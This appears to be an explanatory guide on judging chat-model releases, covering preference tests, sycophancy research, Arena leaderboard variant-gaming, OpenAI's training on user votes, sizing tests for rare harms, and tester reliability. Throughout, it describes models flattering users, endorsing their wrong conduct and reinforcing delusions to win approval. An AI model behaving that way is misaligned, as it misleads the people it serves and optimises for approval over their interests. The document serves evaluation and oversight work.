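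In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply had a warm or neutral tone, and the other varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

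| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Across the experiments, people who got sycophantic replies rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality than people who got non-sycophantic replies rated theirs. They also trusted the model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, half of the people who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A developer who looked only at ratings and intended return would have picked the version that made people less willing to apologise.

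The study has limits that matter for a release decision. It compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so it can't show what happens when one version flatters slightly more than another, which is the usual situation in an A/B test. It mostly measured intentions, straight after a single interaction, in English-speaking Americans. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic setting, where willingness to make amends fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Nobody knew who had been at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. Even so, the ratings rose in every experiment where people became less willing to make amends.

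Cheng and colleagues also found that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". A developer therefore can't solve the problem by adding a survey question about whether the model was honest.

More recent work suggests that the preference for validation is small on average and concentrated in particular kinds of conversation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses from three datasets of human choices: the Anthropic dataset used in the 2023 study; data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models; and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The gap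 was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

The averages concealed large differences. The gap rose to 23.4 points when a Chatbot Arena user made an invalid claim about a moral or interpersonal matter. For the same kind of claim, it was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, and people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The language model that did the grading matched human labels on about 92% of validation items, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence. But the datasets differ enough to suggest that the result of a preference test depends heavily on who votes and what the developer asks them to judge. A chat product's own users, voting on answers about their own lives, are more like the Chatbot Arena voters than like the other two groups.

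Preference votes are also not the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. Preference training raised it in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The study did not test heavy training on votes from a live product's users, so its results don't show that this practice is safe. Still, a team can't assume a candidate is free of sycophancy just because its training left out user votes.

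### A clear win and an invisible harm

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 5,000 users each compare the old and new versions side by side, and 52% prefer the new one. If users had no preference, the share choosing the new version would vary by chance around 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,000) = 0.0071

or about 0.7 percentage points. The result is 2.8 standard errors above even, which would happen by luck less than once in 100 tests. The reviewers can be confident that users do prefer the new version.

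An overall preference score gives little information about how many users care which version they get, or how much. The new version would win 52% of votes if 4% of users strongly preferred it and everyone else chose at random. It would also win 52% if 60% of users chose it 60% of the time and the other 40% chose it 40% of the time. In the second case, the update makes the product worse for 40% of users.

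Suppose the new version also doubles a serious harm, such as reinforcing a delusion, from 0.07% of users to 0.14%. In an A/B test with 5,000 users in each group, we would expect 3.5 cases with the old version and 7 with the new. The standard error of the difference is about √(3.5 + 7), or 3.2 cases, so the expected difference is only 1.1 standard errors. In about one test in six, the new version would show no more cases than the old one.

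The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.07% and 0.14%, n is about 34,000. The test that settled which version users prefer was about seven times too small to detect a doubling of the harm.

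Even 34,000 users per group are enough only if someone counts the cases. A user with a reinforced delusion may give the conversation a thumbs-up and come back the next day, which counts as a success on the standard measures. If the developer's method for finding cases misses half of them, both observed rates halve and the test needs about 67,000 users per group. A large company can easily run a test of that size, and for a harm like this it should. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and for a product that size an extra 0.07% would be 350,000 people.

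### A public leaderboard made of votes

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It runs preference tests in public and ranks models by the results. A visitor types a prompt, gets two responses and picks the better one without knowing which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method of estimating strength from who beats whom. On its scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

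P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a and b are the two scores. A 100-point lead means that A wins 64% of the time, and the 52% win in the example above corresponds to a lead of about 14 points.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the second-place ranking of one of them, Maverick, on LMArena. Meta had entered an "experimental" version, whose responses were longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". When LMArena tested the standard Maverick, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025).

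The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder pointed out that leaderboard scores were often very close, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. But the case gives reviewers a good reason to confirm that the model with the high score is the one the company is about to release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google in the same three months. The site let companies test variants anonymously and publish only the one they chose. This selects variants by score, so the winner's score will usually overstate its quality.

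To measure the effect, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. The margin of error was around 20 points for each score in the first pair and slightly more in the second. The identical copies differed by 17 points, which is more than the 14 points that a 52% win rate is worth. A company that could choose which score to publish would therefore gain more by luck than it would from many real updates.

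Arena disputed much of this in a public reply. It said that the two identical copies had scored within the expected noise, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It also objected that the paper's simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product.

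Arena's argument about size is stronger. The paper's figures are inconsistent, since another passage describes a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena is right that new votes on the released model will remove the part of the score that came from luck. They won't remove what the company gained by choosing the variant that was best at winning votes, because that advantage is real and will persist in new votes. Arena regards this as a benefit, and The Decoder quotes its operators as saying that if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". That depends on whether voters favor good answers, and the research on flattery shows that they sometimes don't.

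LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, tried to correct for part of this by introducing style control, which adjusts the ranking for response length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and to how positive or negative a response sounds.

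These adjustments can correct only for features that someone thought to count. A plain, short answer that agrees with a false belief would keep nearly all its advantage. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied tone, neutral sycophantic replies influenced people's judgments as much as warm ones did, which suggests that the influence comes mostly from the content. Style control can also overcorrect. Some questions need long answers, and an adjustment for length may then penalize a model for being thorough.

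Arena has since tightened its rules for models tested before release. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force from 30 April 2026, requires a company that offers a model on the site before its public release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the score. It also labels the score of any anonymously tested model preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. But companies may still test several variants in private and withdraw the ones they don't like, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and cap the number of variants.

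Before using an Arena score, a reviewer should ask how many variants the company tried and whether the score is still preliminary. Scores from different dates may not be comparable either, so the reviewer should also check Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for changes in method.

### Training on the comparisons

OpenAI used preference comparisons for training as well as testing. The fullest account, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, relies largely on unnamed people who worked on the models. Low (2025) reposted it in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

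According to the Journal, early versions of GPT-4o with a lot of this training showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one did far better than expected when OpenAI put it on LMArena anonymously. The training also produced a large rise in daily active users. Engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

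This may explain why OpenAI's two posts about the April 2025 update seemed to disagree on whether training on thumbs votes was new. If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI had long been training GPT-4o on user preferences in another form, and the update added thumbs votes to a model that already tended to please people. That would also fit with the fact that the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the history of its reward signals.

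The account also shows how several encouraging results can amount to a single piece of evidence. OpenAI's internal "win rate" and LMArena's ranking are both based on side-by-side choices, and LUPO trained the model on such choices, so the model should do well on both tests. Reviewers who count the internal win, the leaderboard position and the rise in usage as three independent reasons to release will be much too confident.

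In early December 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 ahead on LMArena, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff. He told them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should be at the top of rankings such as LMArena's. The Journal reports that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman said the company balances that feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

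It is reasonable to learn from users, who know better than anyone whether an answer helped them. But the memo also makes a high rank on a preference leaderboard a goal in itself. Once a company does that, its reviewers should give the leaderboard result very little weight as evidence that a candidate is good.

### Repairs and their limits

The most direct fix is to add a guardrail metric. Alongside the votes, the developer could sample conversations from both versions, have a grader mark the sycophantic answers, and require that they be no more common in the new version than in the old one.

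The exact rule can decide whether a candidate passes. Suppose the grader checks 2,000 conversations from each version and marks 5% of the old version's and 6% of the new version's as sycophantic. The difference is not statistically significant, so the candidate would pass a rule that forbids only significant increases. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 2.4. It is safer to set the largest acceptable rise in advance, say 1.5 points, and require the whole interval to lie below it, which this candidate would fail. If the true rise were 1 point, the developer would need about 16,000 conversations from each version to show that it was within the limit. A small test makes this rule harder to pass, but makes a rule that forbids only significant increases easier to pass.

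Segment analysis splits an average result into results for separate groups. The Chatbot Arena results suggest that grouping conversations by what the user needs is more useful than grouping them by kind of user, such as new and long-standing customers. A developer could compare votes separately for conversations in which the user says something false, asks for a verdict on a personal conflict, or shows signs of distress. If the new version wins mainly in those conversations, the developer should have someone read them before treating the result as an improvement.

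Small segments give weak evidence, however. In a 5,000-person test, a segment with 2% of the participants has 100 people, and the new version's share of their votes has a standard error of 5 points. The test would reliably detect only a preference of about 64 to 36 or stronger in that segment. Checking many segments also raises the risk of false positives. With 20 independent segments and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The developer should name the few segments that matter most before the test starts, and check any surprising result in the others with a new test.

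To detect slow effects, developers need a longer holdout, in which a random group stays on the old version for weeks or months while everyone else moves to the new one. This can reveal whether early enthusiasm fades. It won't help much if the developer measures only return visits, because people who become dependent on a model will keep coming back. Developers also need to compare the two groups in another way, such as by surveying users about their lives outside the product or periodically checking sampled conversations. Holdouts can also take too long. OpenAI updated GPT-4o every few months, so a six-month holdout would usually have ended after the company had replaced the version under test, though the results could still inform later releases.

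A composite criterion combines several measures into one score. Ron Kohavi, who ran online experiments at Microsoft, and colleagues call it an overall evaluation criterion. A team agrees on it before the test and chooses measures that it can collect quickly and expects to predict long-term success. At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug that made the results worse raised both searches per user and revenue, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and clicked on more advertisements. Kohavi and colleagues therefore favoured the number of separate visits per user over the number of searches. That measure works for a search engine, which people leave once they have an answer, but it is much riskier for a chatbot because flattery can also increase visits.

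The result of a composite score depends on its weights. For example, a team might take the new version's lead in preference votes, in percentage points above 50, and subtract k times the percentage-point rise in its rate of sycophantic answers. If the new version wins 52% of votes and its sycophancy rate rises by 1 point, the score is 2 − k, so it passes if k is 1 and fails if k is 3. No experiment can determine k, because it is a judgment about how much pleasing people matters compared with misleading them. The team should set k before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose a value that permits the launch. For the most serious harms, an absolute limit is better than a weight, because then no gain in preference votes can offset them.

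All of these repairs depend on measuring the right behaviour. To look for a fault that nobody has thought to measure, someone has to read conversations, and it is best to start with those where users preferred the new version. If a fault appears in 3% of them, a person who reads 100 at random has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but the chance drops to 13% if the fault appears in only 0.14%.

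## Running expert tests and judging how far to trust them

Expert testers can find faults that reading users' conversations would reveal only after some users had encountered them. But when thousands of users prefer a new version, a few testers saying it feels off is a weak reason to withhold it, unless the company has good reason to trust those testers on that kind of question. Whether it does depends largely on how it runs the test.

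### What people do when they test models informally

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", the informal testing that ordinary users do. Nearly all were technical people who use AI tools daily. Of the 51, 82% had tested models informally, most often by trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. These percentages don't describe users in general, because people who volunteer for a survey about testing models are more likely than most to test them.

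The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons from sources such as blogs, forums and video reviews. They concluded that people adapt both what they ask a model and how they judge the answer. To test whether this changes the result, they invented four users, ranging from a beginning student to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite 100 benchmark coding problems as each user might phrase them. If only one of two answers worked, it won. Otherwise, language models judged which answer suited that user better.

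For the beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons on the original problems, 6% on neutral paraphrases, and 77% on the rewritten problems. For the advanced developer, its win rate fell from 91% on the original problems to 58% on the rewritten ones. The researchers' reading of the answers suggests that this is because GPT-5.1 tends to give a terse solution to a bare problem, while the smaller model explains at length. Testers who paste in bare problems will therefore learn little about how GPT-5.1 responds to users who say they are beginners.

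The size of these shifts is uncertain. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgments, and they agreed well with each other and with the language models on the original problems but not on the rewritten ones. Still, an earlier study, *VibeCheck* (2024), also found that qualitative differences between models measurably affect how people judge them. If a company's testers are all model designers, it will mostly learn how well its model suits people in that profession.

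### Setting up the test

A company therefore needs several kinds of tester. Model designers have used many earlier versions, so they are well placed to notice when a new one behaves differently. Domain experts such as doctors can recognise an answer that is fluent but wrong. Outsiders ask the questions that real users ask, and they are under no pressure to meet a launch date. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users give direct feedback before launch. People who opt in are probably enthusiasts, so a company should also recruit some people who aren't.

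Testers should begin without a checklist. If the company asks them to look for sycophancy, they will probably find more of it and less of everything else. After a session or two of open-ended use, they can check for specific risks, including faults found in earlier releases and breaches of the company's behaviour policy. They can also add items from Itzhak and colleagues' list of what people judge in practice, such as how the model handles an ambiguous request, whether it is stable across repeated runs, and whether the user feels a loss of control.

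Testers who use only the candidate have to compare it with their memory of the old model. It is better to give them the candidate, the current version and an older version that the company trusts, without revealing which is which. The older version guards against the kind of drift that meant OpenAI rolled back to a model that was itself sycophantic. A few comparisons should contain two responses from the same version, to show how often testers report a difference that isn't there. Regular users may recognise a version by its style, so the company should also ask them to guess which one is new, and should not treat the comparison as truly blind if they usually guess correctly.

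*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, has a blinding procedure worth copying. Two experts independently labelled 200 sampled outputs and could flag cases as ambiguous. They saw the instruction, history, screenshot and safety rules, but not the model's name or the automated scores. The researchers measured agreement before a third expert settled the uncertain cases. In a release review, hiding the scores matters as much as hiding the name, because testers who know that a candidate has won its A/B test have a reason to doubt their own reaction to it.

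Some tests need to be long conversations, because a model may correct a false belief in its first reply and accept it by the tenth. Memory of past conversations can also change a model's behaviour, so a few testers should each use one account for their own affairs for at least a week before they report.

All testers should write down their findings before they discuss them, because once a group has talked, some people may agree with one person's opinion only out of politeness. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein observe in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that organisations tend to suppress doubts gradually as they commit to a plan. They recommend Klein's "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has ended in disaster and each member takes two minutes to write down why. The facilitator then collects the reasons one person at a time, starting with the leader. Before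 a release, the team could imagine that the company had withdrawn the model within a week.

Each flag should include the conversation that prompted it and a severity rating, on a scale that gives an example for every level. Testers should rate severity separately from frequency, which they can't estimate well. Some disagreements about severity matter more than others. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), the people rating harm disagreed most often over the two lowest levels, a complete refusal and a harmless but engaged reply. Confusing those two would rarely change a release decision, though confusing the two highest might.

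The company should keep a log of every flag and its outcome. The log should also list the candidates that a tester passed and any faults that emerged in them later, so that it records the tester's misses as well as successes. If a flag leads the company to drop a candidate, somebody should still test that candidate for the suspected fault to find out whether the tester was right.

### How likely testers are to find a fault

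Suppose a fault appears in a proportion p of responses, and a tester makes n independent tries. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that it fails to appear every time.

| Rate of the fault | 30 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

A tester who makes 300 random tries will probably find a fault that affects one response in 100 but probably miss one that affects one in 1,000. If the tester finds no fault in 300 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. These figures assume that testers recognise the fault whenever it appears. If they recognise it only half the time, a 1% fault is as hard to find as a 0.5% one, and the chance of catching it in 300 tries falls from 95% to 78%.

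Skilled testers can find a fault with far fewer prompts because they choose ones likely to expose it. Someone who suspects sycophancy can describe a reckless plan with obvious pride and see whether the model objects. If a fault appears in 1% of responses to random prompts but 10% of responses to prompts like that, 30 such prompts have a 96% chance of exposing it, slightly better than 300 random ones. The tester then knows the fault exists but has almost no idea how often users will meet it.

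When a fault develops only over many turns, a whole conversation counts as one try. If the fault occurs in 1% of long conversations, testers who run 30 of them have a 26% chance of seeing it. They won't find it by asking single questions, however many they ask.

When every response shifts slightly, testers encounter the change immediately, but no single response is bad enough to report. The over-validating tone of HH, the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew, may have been partly a shift of this kind. Blind comparisons can detect it. Suppose testers see 200 pairs, each with one response from the current model and one from the candidate, and say which flatters the user more. If the versions don't differ, testers should pick the candidate about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, calculated as for users' votes. If they pick it 60% of the time, the result is about 2.8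 standard errors above half, which is strong evidence of a real shift. Itzhak and colleagues' annotators each judged 12 pairs on seven qualities in about an hour. At that pace, 200 pairs would take about 17 hours.

However, the calculation treats all 200 judgments as independent, and judgments by the same person are not. One tester may regard any warm reply as flattery and mark 20 pairs accordingly. The usual correction divides the number of pairs by

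1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per tester and ρ is the correlation between one tester's judgments. With ten testers, 20 pairs each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The 200 pairs are then worth about 69 independent ones, and the same 60% is only 1.7 standard errors above half. With 40 testers judging five pairs each, it would be 2.4. It is therefore better to recruit more testers than to give each one more pairs. If a single tester judges all 200, the company learns only about that tester.

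### The case against expert judgment

Research on prediction gives a serious reason to ignore testers' impressions whenever measurements are available. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing how well human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas forecast outcomes such as academic success and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000 Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

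Part of the explanation is that people apply their own rules inconsistently. In a 1970 study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the clinicians' rules consistently.

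Staff at software companies also often expect improvements that don't come. Kohavi (2022) reports that 33% of tested ideas succeeded at Microsoft, 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% at Airbnb Search. Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) adds that about a third of Microsoft's ideas had negative results. Someone had thought each of these ideas good enough to build, though the low success rates also partly reflect how hard it is to improve a mature product.

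Specialists do badly when researchers ask them to predict test results directly. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing tried to pick the winners of 50 real tests. They were right 48.5% of the time. A majority vote got 24 right, because the practitioners tended to make the same mistakes. In an earlier survey by Kohavi, more than 200 practitioners predicted the results of eight tests. They averaged 2.3 correct, and nobody won the prize he had offered for getting six right.

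In GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study*, over 100 professionals made 1,391 guesses about 13 A/B tests and got the direction right about 64% of the time. Always guessing "improvement" would have been right about 77% of the time, because 10 of the 13 real effects were positive. Experience made little difference. Averaging five people's guesses reduced the typical error from 2.8 percentage points to 2.3, and larger groups did no better. Adding people did not change the group's tendency to guess too high.

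AI researchers have no obvious advantage in predicting results in their own field. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), groups of five researchers predicted which research idea in each of 45 pairs would work better. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised this to 60%, but the study chose those researchers by their scores on the same questions, which inflates the figure. With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the groups may have had some skill, but they can't have had much.

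Expert testers at an AI company are likely to make the same errors, because they are often colleagues who have absorbed the same behaviour policy and use the same product all day. If five testers each have a 30% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one catches it is 83% when their chances are independent, but only 30% when they all notice the same things.

Testers may also object to a model just because it has changed. Many ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model, and people who work with a model every day could easily be as attached to its habits. Testers who object to every update will object to the bad ones too, so a correct objection from them doesn't show that they can recognize a bad update. Someone who accepts these points could argue that OpenAI's main failure in April 2025 was not having a sycophancy evaluation, and that people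 remember its testers' unease only because that update went wrong.

### When intuition deserves trust

This evidence is a strong reason not to rely on testers to predict averages. If testers expect users to dislike a version but a sound A/B test shows that users like it, the company should trust the test on what users like. Testers may still be able to recognise a bad response when they read one.

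Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition works. They agreed that an intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what the expert is judging, and the expert must have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under identifiable conditions like these.

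Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital that dismissed the nurses' unease because the blood test was negative would have lost time in treating the infant.

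Meehl's evidence fits a case like this poorly. In the studies he reviewed, someone had already chosen the outcome to predict and the information to feed into the formula. Kahneman and Klein point out that a formula needs an adequate list of variables, a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases. A company has none of these for a fault that nobody has thought of. Even when the variables are good, formulas don't always beat expert judgment. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to clinical judgment, though the evidence came from a limited number of studies.

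The same person can be expert at one task and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A model designer may likewise be good at noticing that a reply praises a foolish plan, since the evidence is on the screen, but bad at predicting whether such replies will change how often people return. A review should therefore ask testers what they saw and use experiments to predict averages.

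Kahneman and Klein count recognising that a situation is unfamiliar as a mark of authentic expertise, as when a doctor realises that a case fits no known category and starts a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But they also stress that people can't reliably tell their good intuitions from their bad ones, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The reasonable response to a tester's unease is therefore to look for its cause, and the tester's confidence should have little influence on how hard the company looks.

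Most model testers get too little feedback on their judgments. A nurse learns within days whether an infant was ill, but a tester whose flag is overruled may never hear whether users ran into trouble. The wrong feedback would be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his hunches came true. If a company judges its testers by whether users liked the models they approved, it will teach them to approve models that flatter users. The log should instead record whether the faults that testers reported were real.

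### How far testers agree

If two testers disagree about the same response, at least one of their judgments is unreliable in some respect. Researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when one rater's score barely helps predict another's.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by four AI models to invented mental health prompts. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same rubric, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum acceptable level. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where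 a company most needs a clear answer, and least about attention-deficit disorder.

Some psychiatrists consistently scored higher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so the disagreement was not random. In interviews, they described different but coherent approaches. One put safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and another on the person's culture. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review in which Shanteau listed psychiatry among the professions whose experienced members often perform poorly, and attributed this to features of their task such as unpredictable outcomes and poor feedback.

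In other fields, experts agree closely. For *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 examples of models' defences and 50 potentially harmful responses, without knowing which model had produced them. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, was 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. The harm raters in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* also agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

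The simplest explanation is that "would this help someone make a weapon?" has a more definite answer than "is this a good reply to a suicidal person?". Part of the gap could also be statistical. The ICC compares differences between responses with differences between raters, so it falls when the responses are all of similar quality. If most of the 360 mental health responses were reasonably good, even modest disagreements would produce a low figure. But this wouldn't explain the consistent differences between the psychiatrists or what they said in the interviews, so I wouldn't expect a better rubric alone to make them agree.

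Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, A/B testing specialists agreed with one another and with language models about which web pages should win, but their agreement was unrelated to which pages actually won. When testers disagree, a flag can still be useful, because one tester may have seen something that the others lack the training to see.

A company should be careful about averaging severity ratings. An average of 3 on a five-point scale might mean that all three testers found a response mediocre, or that one found it excellent, one mediocre and one dangerous. Reviewers should see each rating and the reason for it. Sometimes the reasons will show that a tester missed a sentence or misread the scale, and the company can correct that. But if two psychiatrists both understand a reply and still disagree about how directive a model should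 be with a suicidal user, asking more psychiatrists won't settle the question. The company has to choose an approach for its model and write it into the rubric before the next round of testing.

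## Turning a vague concern into a measurement

Reviewers can't weigh a tester's remark that a model "feels off" against an A/B result until someone decides what to count. With current tools, a team can often turn such a remark into a measured rate within days. Most of the effort goes into defining the fault.

### From an impression to a rate

Suppose several testers say that a candidate seems too eager. The team collects the conversations that prompted the remark, gives the same prompts to the current model, and compares each pair of replies. The team also lists possible explanations. The candidate may praise users more, accept more of their false claims, end more replies with a question that keeps users talking, or just write longer replies. These explanations call for different fixes, and reading the paired replies will often rule some of them out.

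The team next needs a grading rule that two people could apply separately and get the same result. "Does the reply endorse the user's plan without mentioning a serious risk that the user has described?" is easier to check against the text than "Is this reply sycophantic?", which depends too much on each grader's judgment.

A precise scoring rule can still measure the wrong thing. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reused a sycophancy test from Sharma and colleagues (2023), in which the user responds to an answer by asking "Are you sure?". The test's scorer detected apologetic language but not whether the model had changed its answer. A model that apologised but kept its answer would have counted as sycophantic, so the researchers added a second grader.

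People can't read thousands of replies, so a language model usually applies the rule, and the team has to find out how often it errs. People label a sample of replies from both versions, without knowing which version wrote each one, and the team compares their labels with the grader's. If r is the true rate of the fault, s is the share of faulty replies that the grader catches, and f is the share of sound replies that it marks by mistake, the measured rate will be

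m = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose the fault rises from 2% of replies to 4%, and the grader catches 80% of faulty replies but also marks 3% of sound ones. The measured rate will be 4.5% for the old version and 6.1% for the new one, so a doubling looks like a rise of about a third. Nearly two-thirds of the replies marked in the old version will be false alarms. The team can recover the true rates by rearranging the formula:

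r = (m − f) / (s − f)

This correction fails if the grader's errors differ between versions, for example because the new model flatters people more subtly and the grader misses more of it. The team should therefore estimate s and f separately for each version.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a free Anthropic tool of the same name that automates much of this work. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios likely to provoke it, plays the user, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The team built four evaluations in a few days, including one for delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's delusions. They ran it on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations per model, and counted every score of 7 or more as an instance of delusional sycophancy.

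To check the scoring, they labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, and agreement was best at the top and bottom of the scale, where it matters most for a count based on a threshold. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so they reveal little about how well Claude recognises any single behaviour. A company that plans to block a release over sycophancy needs many more labelled examples of sycophancy.

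Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on models they had instructed to display a particular quirk. It distinguished these from the ordinary versions for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. A release team can run a similar check with little effort by instructing its current model to flatter users and confirming that the measured rate of flattery goes up.

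### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI went through most of these steps when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. The company describes the investigation in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for the check to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

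At the time, these counts did not look especially alarming. A 175% rise means 2.75 times the old rate, which OpenAI has not published. A rare word can become nearly three times as common without most users noticing.

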